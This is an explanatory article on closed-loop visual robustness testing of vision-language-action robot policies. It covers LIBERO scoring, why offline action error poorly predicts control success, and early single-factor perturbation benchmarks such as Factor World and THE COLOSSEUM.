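# Closed-loop visual robustness tests for vision-language-action robot policies

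## What a vision-language-action policy is and how its success is measured

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate." Researchers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from large collections of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work so that it outputs movements instead of words. The best policies complete over 95% of the tasks in the simulated benchmarks that researchers use to compare them.

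Closed-loop visual robustness tests measure how much of a policy's success remains when the view changes. A tester moves an object, alters the lighting, blanks out a camera or delays its images, and lets the policy attempt the whole task. "Closed-loop" means the policy's own movements determine which images it receives next, so an early mistake affects the rest of the attempt.

### From images to movement

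OpenVLA-OFT is a useful example because several later robustness benchmarks include it. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, built it from OpenVLA, an older policy with 7 billion parameters. The full version takes four inputs. The first is an image from a fixed third-person camera that views the whole workspace. The second is an image from a wrist camera, mounted on the arm near the gripper, that shows the fingers and anything between them up close. The third is proprioception, the robot's reading of its own joint angles and hand position. The fourth is the instruction. The network converts each camera image into 256 vectors, one per patch of the picture, converts the instruction into vectors too, and adds a single vector for proprioception. The language model then processes all these vectors together and outputs numbers.

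The policy outputs seven numbers for each time step: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The original OpenVLA produced one step at a time. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight steps at once, a sequence called an action chunk, and the robot carries out all eight before the network receives new images. At 20 steps per second, the usual rate in simulation, the robot moves for 0.4 seconds without new images. Kim and colleagues found that running whole chunks improved both speed and success. Chunking and a quicker way of producing the numbers together raised average success on their benchmark from 76.5% to 90.2%.

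Other policies take a new camera image before they have executed the whole chunk. Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, uses one that predicts 16 steps, executes the first eight and then plans again. Chunking matters for visual tests because if a camera goes black and recovers between two readings, the policy never receives the black image.

Proprioception helps, but a policy can rely on it too heavily and neglect the camera images. On a real two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues saw another VLA policy, RDT-1B, fail to move a bowl into place and still pour the ingredients where the bowl should have been. They suspected that the policy relied more on the arm's reported state than on the images.

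### Training by imitation

VLA policies learn mostly by copying recorded actions. Kim and colleagues first trained OpenVLA on a million recorded robot episodes from the Open X-Embodiment collection, then fine-tuned it on the benchmark's own demonstrations, about 500 for each group of ten tasks. At every recorded step $t$, the network receives the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, and training reduces the average of $|\pi(o_t,\ell)-a_t|$, the gap between the policy's output and the recorded action $a_t$. This average doesn't measure whether the policy completes the task, such as getting the bowl onto the plate.

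A world-action model (WAM) also learns to predict how the scene will change. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA policy adapts a vision-language model and learns from actions alone, while a WAM adapts a video model and learns from future observations as well. In the formal description in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a VLA policy maps past observations and the instruction to the next $H$ actions, $a_{t:t+H}$, while a WAM produces the pair $(o_{t:t+H}, a_{t:t+H})$. The paper on UniWAM, a WAM cited in the first survey, argues that robot actions are a VLA policy's only training signal about physics and that video would supply more.

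WAMs use their predictions in quite different ways, so the label alone does not establish whether a robot acts on generated images. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) explains that some WAMs generate future images and derive actions from them, while others compress the future into an internal code. According to *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026), FastWAM predicts the future during training but outputs only actions when the robot runs.

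### Open loop and closed loop

In open-loop evaluation, researchers show a trained policy recorded observations and compare its actions with the recorded ones, without moving a robot. In closed-loop evaluation, they let the policy act, feed it the observations that its actions produce, and check whether it finishes the task. *HINT-WAM* (2026) uses both, setting aside 393 of 3,921 recorded episodes to measure prediction error and running 50 new closed-loop episodes on each of 90 tasks to measure success. Open-loop evaluation is easy to run, but the recorded observations don't change when the policy makes a mistake, so a low prediction error is weak evidence that the policy will succeed when it controls a robot.

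The term "closed-loop" causes confusion because engineers also say that a robot executes a chunk "open loop" when it runs those eight steps without using new camera images. "Open loop" here describes the controller, and the evaluation is still closed-loop as long as each new chunk starts from images that reflect the robot's earlier movements.

### LIBERO, and one attempt at a task

Most of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a Franka Emika Panda arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed it for a different purpose, lifelong learning, in which a policy learns tasks one after another and should not forget the old ones. VLA researchers kept the tasks, the demonstrations and the success checker, and dropped the sequence. They normally report four suites of ten tasks each:

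- **LIBERO-Spatial:** every task is to put a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls are present, and only their location tells them apart.
- **LIBERO-Object:** every task is to pick up and place a different object.
- **LIBERO-Goal:** the objects and their arrangement stay the same, and the goal changes.
- **LIBERO-Long,** also called LIBERO-10: tasks with several stages. It comes from a larger suite of 100 tasks, whose other 90 form LIBERO-90.

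Liu and colleagues supply 50 demonstrations for each task, which human operators recorded by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. A short file describes the task's scene and goal. In their printed example, the robot must open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl in it. The bowl starts somewhere within a 5 cm square on the table, always in the same orientation, and the cabinet starts within a 2 cm square. The file states the goal as two conditions, with no partial credit for meeting only one: the top drawer is open, and the bowl is in it. The checker reads these conditions from the simulator's own record of where things are, so it needs no images or human judge.

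One attempt at a task is called a rollout or episode. In one Spatial task, for example, the robot has to pick up the black bowl between the plate and a ramekin and put it on the plate. The simulator loads one of 50 fixed initial states, which LIBERO provides for every task so that all policies face the same starts. In the procedure that *ELMO* (2026) describes, the arm then holds still for ten steps with the gripper open while the scene settles, and both cameras deliver images of 256 by 256 pixels. The policy receives the images with the instruction, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats with new images. The episode ends as soon as the checker finds that the goal has been reached. If time runs out first, the episode counts as a failure, as *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) specifies.

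Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, note that the limit on the Spatial suite is usually 220 steps, or 11 seconds at 20 steps per second. A policy with eight-step chunks therefore receives at most 28 observations of the scene. *PREM* (2026) gives 280 steps for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long, or 14, 15 and 26 seconds. Not everyone follows these conventional limits. *ELMO* allows 280 steps on Spatial, and Liu and colleagues originally allowed 600 on every suite. A longer limit can only help a policy, so small differences between published scores may reflect different step limits.

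The success rate is the share of rollouts that reach the goal. As a formula it estimates

$$J(\pi)=P\big(\exists\, t\le H:\ G(s_t,\ell)=1\big),$$

the probability that at some step $t$ before the limit $H$ the state of the simulated world, $s_t$, satisfies the goal condition $G$ for the instruction. (Here $H$ is the length of the episode, not of the chunk.) With 50 rollouts per task, a suite takes 500 and the four suites take 2,000, and a single rollout moves a suite's score by 0.2 points.

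### Scores in the nominal condition

The nominal condition is the unaltered test, with the same cameras, the same lighting and nearly the same placements as in the demonstrations. The robustness benchmarks measure or quote the success rate under this condition as their baseline. The table compares these rates, in percent and averaged over the four suites, from Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), *LIBERO-Plus*, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), and Cui and colleagues.

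| Policy | Kind | Fei and colleagues | *LIBERO-VPro* | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | VLA | 76.5 | – | – |
| NORA | VLA | 87.9 | – | 83.8 |
| MolmoAct | VLA | – | – | 84.5 |
| π0 | VLA | 94.2 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| π0.5 | VLA | – | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| X-VLA | VLA | – | – | 97.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | – | – | 97.3 |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | – | 97.0 | 95.0 (Long only) |
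| LaWAM | WAM | – | 98.5 | – |
| FastWAM | WAM | – | 98.8 | – |

The best LIBERO scores are already close to 100%. OpenVLA-OFT reached 97.1% in February 2025, and in July 2026 *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported an average of 97.6%, with LIBERO-90 included as a fifth suite. Scores for the same policy can differ by two points or more between research groups, as they do for π0 and NORA. Some reported scores are also slightly inflated. For example, Kim and colleagues tested their policy at several stages of training and reported the best result of each run. A one-point gap between two policies near 97% is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

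### Why a high score can rest on memory

The larger problem is that the test differs little from the training data. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a LIBERO test task keeps the instruction, surroundings, objects and goal of its training task, and varies only the starting positions. A bowl can start anywhere in a 5 cm square, which is a small part of the table, but the paper goes too far in calling this variation visually imperceptible.

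A policy that had learned only to reach for the middle of that square would bring its hand within 3.5 cm of the bowl's centre, and Cui and colleagues give the gripper's opening as 7.9 cm. This blind reach would not guarantee a grasp, but the hand would be close enough to complete the grasp with a rough correction from the wrist camera. The policy would never have had to find the bowl on the table. A learned expectation about where an object will be is called a spatial prior. The alternative is visual grounding, which means choosing actions from what the current images show.

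Wang's policy indicates how well recall can do on LIBERO. It stores every frame of the demonstrations with the movement that followed. At run time it compares the current images, arm state and instruction with the stored frames, averages the movements stored with similar frames, and uses a small network to correct the result. Its two networks have 14 million parameters in total, one five-hundredth as many as OpenVLA. With one memory for all 40 tasks, it scores 92.2% on LIBERO, compared with OpenVLA's 76.5%. The policy uses camera images, so it does not replay movements blindly, and its score does not show how the large policies work internally. But since corrected recall can score 92% on LIBERO, the benchmark alone cannot show that a policy does anything more general than recall.

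*HINT-WAM* provides evidence against a policy having memorised the particular test placements. LIBERO generates its fixed test states separately from the demonstrations, and an early version of the HINT-WAM policy did no better on them (78.9%) than on 1,800 random placements that never coincided with them (80.9%). The policy could still rely on the spatial prior, because random placements for the same tasks also put the bowl in its usual part of the table. Testing whether a policy locates the bowl requires putting the bowl somewhere else. Zhou et al. and Fei et al. each did this in October 2025, and success dropped sharply.

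### Three places to intervene

Moving the bowl, adding a second object, closing a drawer or altering the light changes the physical scene. The camera images accurately show the new scene, and if the bowl has moved, the correct robot movement changes too.

A tester can instead leave the scene alone and alter the image stream from the camera to the policy. *LIBERO-VPro* does this in most of its conditions, for instance by masking the bowl or by freezing or delaying one camera's images. Because the bowl has not moved, the movement that worked before would work again.

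The third place is the robot's state or motion. The tester starts the arm in an unusual pose, falsifies the proprioception or distorts the commands. Cui and colleagues rotate every commanded motion by 2 to 25 degrees about the vertical, as if the camera and arm were miscalibrated relative to each other. The first image of such a run is identical to the normal one, and the fault shows only in the path the arm then takes. They call a fault observable if it changes at least one image while the arm and objects are held in place, and latent if it changes none.

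Fei and colleagues' benchmark varies seven factors. Object layout, lighting and background belong to the scene, sensor noise to the image stream, and the arm's starting pose to the robot. Rewording the instruction is not a visual change. Moving the camera is a borderline case because it changes the physical setup but affects only the images, not the objects or the arm. For the policy, it amounts to a change in the image stream.

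The meaning of a success depends on whether the tester changes the physical scene or only the images. A policy that ignores the images and repeats a learned reach will fail if the tester moves the bowl, but succeed if the tester only erases it from the images, because the real bowl is still in its usual place. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore labels its masking conditions diagnostic. A high score under masking can mean that the policy is robust or that it ignores the images, and telling which requires a comparison with another condition.

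## Why error on recorded data does not predict success in control

Someone has to spend minutes watching each rollout on a real robot and then reset the scene by hand. Open-loop evaluation avoids this work by measuring a policy's action error on recorded demonstrations. If that error predicted success, a tester could alter the recorded images, measure how much the error rises, and skip the rollouts. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that error predicts success, and most experiments on simulated cars and robot arms support that doubt.

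### How small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result that Ross and Bagnell proved in an earlier paper. Suppose a policy learns from recordings of an expert who always completes a task in $T$ steps. In the states that the expert visits at step $t$, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon_t$. (Robot movements are continuous, so "different" has to mean "outside some tolerance".) The average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the episode is $\varepsilon$, the error rate that an open-loop evaluation measures. The policy also receives a penalty between 0 and 1 at every step, depending on how badly the task is going.

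Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it stays in states where $\varepsilon_t$ applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the policy may be in a state that no recording contains, and $\varepsilon$ carries no information about its behaviour there. The argument assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step:

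$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon .$$

With $T = 220$, the usual step limit on LIBERO-Spatial, and an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a policy whose mistakes did not affect later steps would make an average of $T\varepsilon = 0.22$ mistakes per episode. The bound allows an average of up to $T^2\varepsilon = 48.4$ wrong steps out of 220. Only a contrived policy reaches it, one that has a 22% chance of a wrong first move, makes no other mistakes on the expert's states, and cannot return to those states after a mistake. If the policy still cannot recover but the same errors are spread evenly over the episode, the average is 24.3 wrong steps.

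Robot benchmarks measure success per episode, and an episode can fail only once. An episode without mistakes succeeds, so the failure rate is at most $T\varepsilon$, the number of steps times the error rate per step. Over 220 steps, 99.9% accuracy per step limits the failure rate to 22%, which guarantees only 78% success. An accuracy of 99.5% guarantees nothing, because 220 × 0.005 is more than 1.

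How far the actual number of mistakes falls below the bound depends on how each mistake affects later steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The previous item is always correct during training, but in use it is the model's own output. The formula for this case gives about 21 mistakes for the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$, nearly a hundred times 0.22. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a milder effect, in which each mistake raises the chance of another by a fixed amount $k$. With $k = 0.01$, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.8.

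Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\varepsilon$ on the extra cost, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could repair any mistake within five steps, $u$ would be about 5 and the extra cost at most 1.1. But in this bound $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and measuring it requires letting the policy act.

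### Two replies to the argument

Action chunks may reduce compounding, but they improve the guarantee on success only to the extent that mistakes cluster in the same chunks. A policy that executes eight steps at a time makes about 28 decisions in 220 steps. If each decision had an error rate of 0.001, the policy would succeed at least 97% of the time. But a chunk is wrong if any of its eight actions is wrong, so its error rate could be as high as 0.008, which brings the failure bound back to 22%. Clustering is plausible because the network produces all eight actions from the same images, and it would fit the gain in success that Kim and colleagues got from executing whole chunks.

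Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weaken the argument in a different way. Behavior cloning is the usual name for training a policy to copy recorded actions, and their question is how many demonstrations it needs. On the older analysis, the number grows with the square of the episode's length. They prove that it grows only in proportion to the length, under four conditions:

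- Training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same state.
- One network serves all time steps.
- Some setting of that network reproduces the expert exactly.

If the total payoff has a fixed ceiling, as it does when an episode is scored only as a success or a failure, episode length no longer matters. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation did not get worse as episodes grew longer.

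This result is encouraging for training robots by imitation, though VLA policies don't meet all its conditions. LIBERO's demonstrations come from people, whose actions vary, and OpenVLA-OFT minimises absolute error instead of log loss. Foster and colleagues changed the estimate of how many demonstrations a policy needs, but inferring performance from a measured error rate, as open-loop evaluation does, still relies on the older inequality. They note that this inequality is tight, even in problems with only three states.

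### Equal error, different outcomes

The bound treats every mistake alike, but the direction of an error also matters. Suppose two policies each misplace the hand by 2 mm at every step, so both have a mean squared error of 4 mm². The first alternates between erring left and right, and after 50 uncorrected steps, or 2.5 seconds, its hand is back on its path. The second always errs to the left, so its hand ends up 10 cm off, more than the full 7.9 cm opening of LIBERO's gripper.

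The drift would reach 10 cm if the policy never corrected it, but a policy that can see its hand drifting may steer back. Recorded data can't show whether it would, because the hand in a recording is always where the demonstrator put it.

### Evidence from simulated driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made the same point about steering in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*: small random errors make a car weave slightly, while a steady bias makes it crash. They trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and tested them repeatedly during training. The networks controlled only the steering angle, while the automated expert that had produced the training data controlled the throttle and brake. Each test had 25 trips, and the main results come from a town and weather that were new to the networks. The table shows how strongly error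 on recorded driving correlated with the share of trips completed, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Error measure | Recorded data | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Front and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera, normal driving | 0.61 |
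| Share of errors above a set fraction of the correct angle | Front camera, normal driving | 0.64 |
| Wrong choice among left, straight and right | Front camera, normal driving | 0.65 |

The 0.39 correlation may be somewhat too low, because Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the models with the worst offline scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when the remaining models differ less. The rise to 0.77 is more informative. The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed from the expert's path. Error predicts driving better when the recordings include such views, as expected from the compounding argument.

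Adding up errors over successive steps predicted driving success no better than the plain error measure, even though it should expose a steady bias. Simple drift does not explain this result. Two networks had similar average error, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The difference seems to have come from brief, large mistakes, which barely change an average over hours of driving.

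Codevilla and colleagues also tried choosing a model as a practitioner would, by training a few variants and keeping the one with the lowest error. The variant with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 such choices. Each choice was among two to four variants, so picking at random would have been right about 4 times.

### Evidence from robot arms

Validation loss is also an unreliable way to choose among saved versions of one policy. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved 30 or 40 checkpoints in each training run and tested each with 50 simulated rollouts. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (the loss on demonstrations kept out of training) had a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint. The last checkpoint fell short of the best by a similar range.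 Luck could explain a 10% gap but not a 100% gap. It accounts for part of the difference because a success rate from 50 rollouts has a standard error of up to 7 points, and the highest of 30 such measurements is usually an overestimate.

Those policies were much smaller than today's VLA policies. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) made the comparison on a real low-cost arm with four kinds of policy, two of which were VLA policies (SmolVLA and π0.5). The arm had to pick up a green ball alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained the policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured the action error of 82 checkpoints on 25 other demonstrations, and ran 930 rollouts. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but no more closely than the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Among checkpoints trained on the same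 demonstrations, error did not predict which would do better.

Across the different kinds of policy, those with higher error tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas a useful error measure would give a strongly negative one. Diffusion Policy, which is not a VLA policy and produces actions by gradually removing noise, had the lowest error of all when trained on uncut recordings, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The +0.90 deserves some caution because it rests on five groups of models and one task. Cowling also averaged the error over 24 future steps for Diffusion Policy and over 100 for ACT, another of the four kinds, and errors grow as policies predict further ahead. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both predict 50 steps. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their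 success rates were 38% and 73%.

Nearly all of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never moved. Demonstrators pause before they begin, so the recordings start with images of a resting arm, paired with the action of staying still. A policy that learns this action gets a very low error on those images. On the robot, it keeps the arm still, receives the same view, and repeats the action. This failure ended 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96% of those with Diffusion Policy trained on uncut recordings. The held-out demonstrations don't contain it because every demonstrator eventually moved. Cutting the idle openings from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

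Once SmolVLA's arm started moving, action error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The number of demonstrations may also explain much of this correlation.

*Let It Be Simple* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison on LIBERO, between a full policy and one without proprioception. On recorded demonstrations, the policy without proprioception makes 0.93 to 1.03 times the full policy's error, apparently because LIBERO's scenes are so uniform that the network can work out the arm's position from the images. In closed loop, it fails. To find out why, the researchers took failed rollouts from LIBERO-Object, restored the simulator to its exact state just before the grasp, and let each policy continue from there. The full policy completed the task in 94.4% of these restarts and the policy without proprioception in 5.6%. Most of these states were therefore still recoverable,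 but the policy without proprioception rarely recovered from them despite its similar open-loop error.

### Where recorded error is still informative

Large differences in error often go with large differences in success. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 policies from scratch on simulated kitchen tasks, with five network sizes and five amounts of data. Going from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task roughly halved the action error and raised success by 33 to 39 percentage points at every network size. But when two policies have similar errors, the one with less error does not always succeed more often. With the most data, a network of 649 million parameters had about 8% less error than one of 85 million, but its average success was slightly lower, at 58.3% against 59.5%.

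*The Great March 100* (2026) likewise found that lower action error went with higher success on real tasks. It compared only three models, and Diffusion Policy did badly on both measures. These results are compatible with Cowling's if the models in *The Great March 100* differed mainly in how well they had learned the movements, rather than in closed-loop failures such as not starting.

Recorded error is therefore a reasonable way to check that training works and to discard policies that have learned very little. Even for these uses, the choice of error measure matters. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise that training adds to recorded actions, and their validation loss measures how well they remove it. In Cowling's runs, this loss was lowest at the first checkpoint every time, so stopping at the lowest loss would have kept that checkpoint. The loss then rose two- to fivefold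 during training, while the error of the actions themselves held steady or fell, by as much as 29%.

### Altering recorded images

An open-loop perturbation test applies this method to robustness. The tester takes a recorded image $o_t$, produces an altered version $o'_t$, and measures how far the predicted action moves:

$$\Delta_t=\lVert \pi(o'_t,\ell)-\pi(o_t,\ell)\rVert .$$

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran such a test on Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA policy with 10 billion parameters that predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. They added noise or artificial fog to the camera images from 1,996 recorded drives, or changed the brightness, and compared the predicted paths without driving a simulated car along them. On clean images, the predicted path was on average 2.00 m from the path the car had taken. Dense fog raised this to 2.09 m and the heaviest noise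 to 2.30 m.

Under the heaviest noise, 70.6% of the predicted paths deviated from the clean prediction by more than 5 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore consider the averages misleading. They call 5 m enough to cross several lanes, which is too strong a reading because the figure can't be a distance between two points on the road. Averaged over all conditions, the deviation is about 10 m, while the clean and altered predictions both lie about 2 m from the recorded path. The figure must combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path, in which case a shift of 63 cm at each point already adds up to 5 m. It is unknown whether any of these paths would have led to a collision, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj name closed-loop simulation as the next step.

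A small change in the prediction is also hard to interpret. Cutting the brightness by 60% added only 0.05 m of error, which was not statistically significant. One proposed explanation is that the model also receives the car's recent motion, which keeps the predicted path roughly right when the images are poor. In a recording, that motion always comes from a competent driver's steering. Proprioception can inflate a robot arm's open-loop score in the same way.

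Tests on recorded data are good at isolating the effect of one input. The recorded state, the instruction and any random noise stay fixed, so a change in the output must come from the altered image. *LA4VLA* (2026) uses such a test to check whether a manipulation policy follows its instructions. With the original images, opposite instructions produced clearly different predicted movements. Substituting another image of the same scene mostly removed the difference, which suggests that the predicted direction had depended more on the image than on the words. *Z-sight* (2026) examines a policy that predicts features of future images and uses them to choose actions. On 11,676 held-out segments recorded from a humanoid robot, replacing the future features with features of the present image raised the action error by 28.3%. Such an effect would be harder to attribute in closed-loop rollouts, because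 the robot is in a different position after the first altered action.

For the same reason, the tests don't measure what happens after that first action. The policy may correct a large $\Delta_t$ in the next chunk, making it harmless, while small errors may ruin the attempt if they all point the same way. The recordings also lack the states that a disturbed policy reaches, such as one where the hand has closed beside the bowl.

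The reference action can also be wrong. If the tester edits the image so that the bowl appears elsewhere, a policy that correctly reaches for the new position gets a large error, while a policy that ignores the image gets a small one.

A frozen camera can affect tests on recorded data and closed-loop tests very differently. On recorded data, the policy gets an image a second or two old, along with current proprioception from a successful demonstration, and its prediction may be only slightly off. In a rollout, the arm keeps moving while the image stays the same, and the gap between the arm's position in the image and its actual position depends on where the policy has moved the arm.

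## Early tests that changed one visual factor at a time, 2021 to 2024

Closed-loop visual tests are older than today's VLA policies. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers ran them mostly on smaller networks, and in doing so settled on a method that the later LIBERO benchmarks took over. The tester first measures a policy's success rate $J_0$ in the nominal condition. Then the tester changes one factor, such as the lighting, keeps the task and the success checker the same, and measures the new rate $J_f$. The comparison is either an absolute loss in percentage points or a ratio:

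$$L_f = J_0 - J_f, \qquad R_f = \frac{J_f}{J_0}.$$

Because only one factor differs between the two sets of rollouts, a drop larger than sampling error must come from that factor. If the tester changed the lighting, table and camera together, the same drop wouldn't show which of them caused it.

In 2021, Xing, Gupta and colleagues published an early example, *KitchenShift*. They trained policies from camera images on a multi-stage task in a simulated kitchen, then changed the lighting, the camera view or the orientation of an object. The policies performed poorly after even minor changes. The benchmark varied seven factors, with fewer than ten settings for each.

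### Which factors are hardest

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) set out to rank the factors by difficulty, on a real robot and in simulation. The real robot's policy used RT-1, a network that maps the last six camera images and an instruction to movements. It learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations. The task was to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from a cabinet top.

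The researchers put coloured filters on lamps, swapped the surrounding objects (usually called distractors), and covered either the cabinet top or the wall behind it with patterned paper. They moved the camera by turning the robot's head. They ran 12 rollouts in each setting, two for each of six objects.

| Change | Settings tried | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7 |
| Background | 3 | 88.9 |
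| Lighting | 2 | 83.3 |
| Distractors | 3 | 80.6 |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8 |
| Camera orientation | 2 | 45.8 |

With 24 or 36 rollouts per factor, the standard errors are 5 to 10 points. The order of background, lighting and distractors could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between those three and the last two is too large to be. The same patterned paper did far more harm as a table cover under the objects than as a background behind them, so its appearance alone can't explain the difference.

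For the simulated half of the study, Xie and colleagues built Factor World, which has 19 tasks and 11 factors. They tested seven of the factors, with 100 new values each, on three of the tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door). Backgrounds, distractors and lighting were again easier than table textures and camera positions. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and moving the table was about as hard as changing its texture.

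The simulation and real-robot rankings differed on backgrounds, which were the easiest factor on the real robot but harder than distractors and lighting in simulation. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because the real demonstrations already contained many backgrounds. Those demonstrations also used a single head pose, which would help explain why camera position was the hardest factor. The ranking therefore partly reflects the training data. It also depends on the size of the changes. When Xie and colleagues widened the range of camera positions from 2.5 cm to 7.5 cm on either side, the performance loss roughly doubled.

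Retraining the robot's policy on only the 35% of demonstrations that came from the test setting showed the influence of training data more directly. On the unaltered tasks, the retrained policy did about as well as the one trained on all the demonstrations, but under the visual changes its success rate was well below the other's.

### Whether two changes are worse than one

Xie and colleagues also changed factors in pairs, and concluded that the effects of most pairs do not compound. On the real robot, the success rate was 52.8% with a new table texture alone, 55.6% with a new texture and a new background, and 50.0% with a new texture and new distractors. In simulation, 16 of the 21 possible pairs had success rates within 6% of the rate for the harder factor alone.

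The real-robot result is weaker than it looks, because backgrounds and distractors did little harm by themselves. Suppose each change had cut success by its usual share, independently of the other. The expected rates would then be

$$\frac{52.8 \times 88.9}{91.7} = 51.2\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{52.8 \times 80.6}{91.7} = 46.4\%,$$

and with a standard error of 8 points, the experiment can't tell these from the observed rates. A benchmark that changed many more factors at once gives a clearer answer.

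### THE COLOSSEUM

Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, took 20 tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that range from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher. They defined 14 factors:

- colour, texture and size of the object that the robot handles
- colour, texture and size of the object that receives it, such as a wine rack
- light colour, table colour, table texture, background texture, distractors and camera pose
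- friction and mass of the object, which do not alter the starting images

Not every factor applies to every task, since opening a drawer, for instance, involves no receiving object.

None of the five models was a VLA policy. PerAct and RVT build a 3D picture of the scene from cameras that also measure depth. R3M and MVP are image encoders pretrained on real-world images and video. The researchers added a small network to each to output actions. These four models learned from 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. VoxPoser needs no demonstrations and uses a large language model to write code that plans the motion. The researchers ran 25 rollouts of each model per task and factor.

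According to the paper's abstract, single changes cost the models 30 to 50% of their success, and all changes together cost over 75%. The two strongest models did somewhat better than that under single changes. Averaging their published per-task results gives the following success rates for the factors that apply to all 20 tasks:

| Change | PerAct (%) | RVT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 43.6 |
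| Object colour | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Light colour | 29.1 | 34.0 |
| Table colour | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Table texture | 23.2 | 45.2 |
| Distractors | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Background texture | 33.5 | 46.4 |
| Camera pose | 36.3 | 42.2 |
| All applicable factors at once | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Each number comes from 500 rollouts and has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the small gains for camera pose and background are probably noise. Moving the camera was the hardest change for Xie's real robot, but it hardly affected PerAct or RVT. Both convert the camera images into a 3D scene before choosing an action, so the viewpoint affects them much less. R3M and MVP process the images directly, and moving the camera was among the changes that hurt their performance most. The difficulty of a factor therefore depends on how the policy processes images, as well as on its training data.

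Averages over tasks can also hide abrupt failures. RVT moved a hanger from one side to the other in 80% of nominal rollouts, 100% of rollouts with a new table texture, and 0% of rollouts with a new table colour.

In the combined condition (the last row of the table), PerAct would have had a success rate of 23.2% and RVT 18.8% if only the hardest single change had mattered. If each of the seven changes had independently cut success by its usual share, the rates would have been about 10% and 6%. The actual rates are close to the second estimate, even though the combined condition also changed other properties, such as object size, where they applied. The accumulated effect of the separate changes therefore seems enough to explain the collapse, without any special interaction between factors. A policy can perform tolerably on every single-factor test and still fail when several mild changes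 occur together.

Pumacay and colleagues then trained PerAct on demonstrations that varied all the factors. This raised its success rate in the combined condition by 21.1 percentage points, but it was still below its nominal rate.

### Absolute loss against relative loss

Models with different nominal scores can change places depending on how a tester expresses the loss. The object-colour results for PerAct and R3M are an example:

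| Model | Nominal (%) | New object colour (%) | Absolute loss (points) | Ratio to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 34.5 | 24.0 | 10.5 | 0.70 |
| R3M | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.14 |

PerAct looks more robust than R3M by the ratio, because it kept 70% of its successes and R3M kept 14%. Absolute loss makes R3M look four times as robust as PerAct, but this is misleading because R3M had only 2.9 percentage points to lose. The ratio is also less reliable when the nominal rate is low. R3M's 0.4% success rate under the visual change represents two successes in 500 rollouts, so two more would have doubled its ratio.

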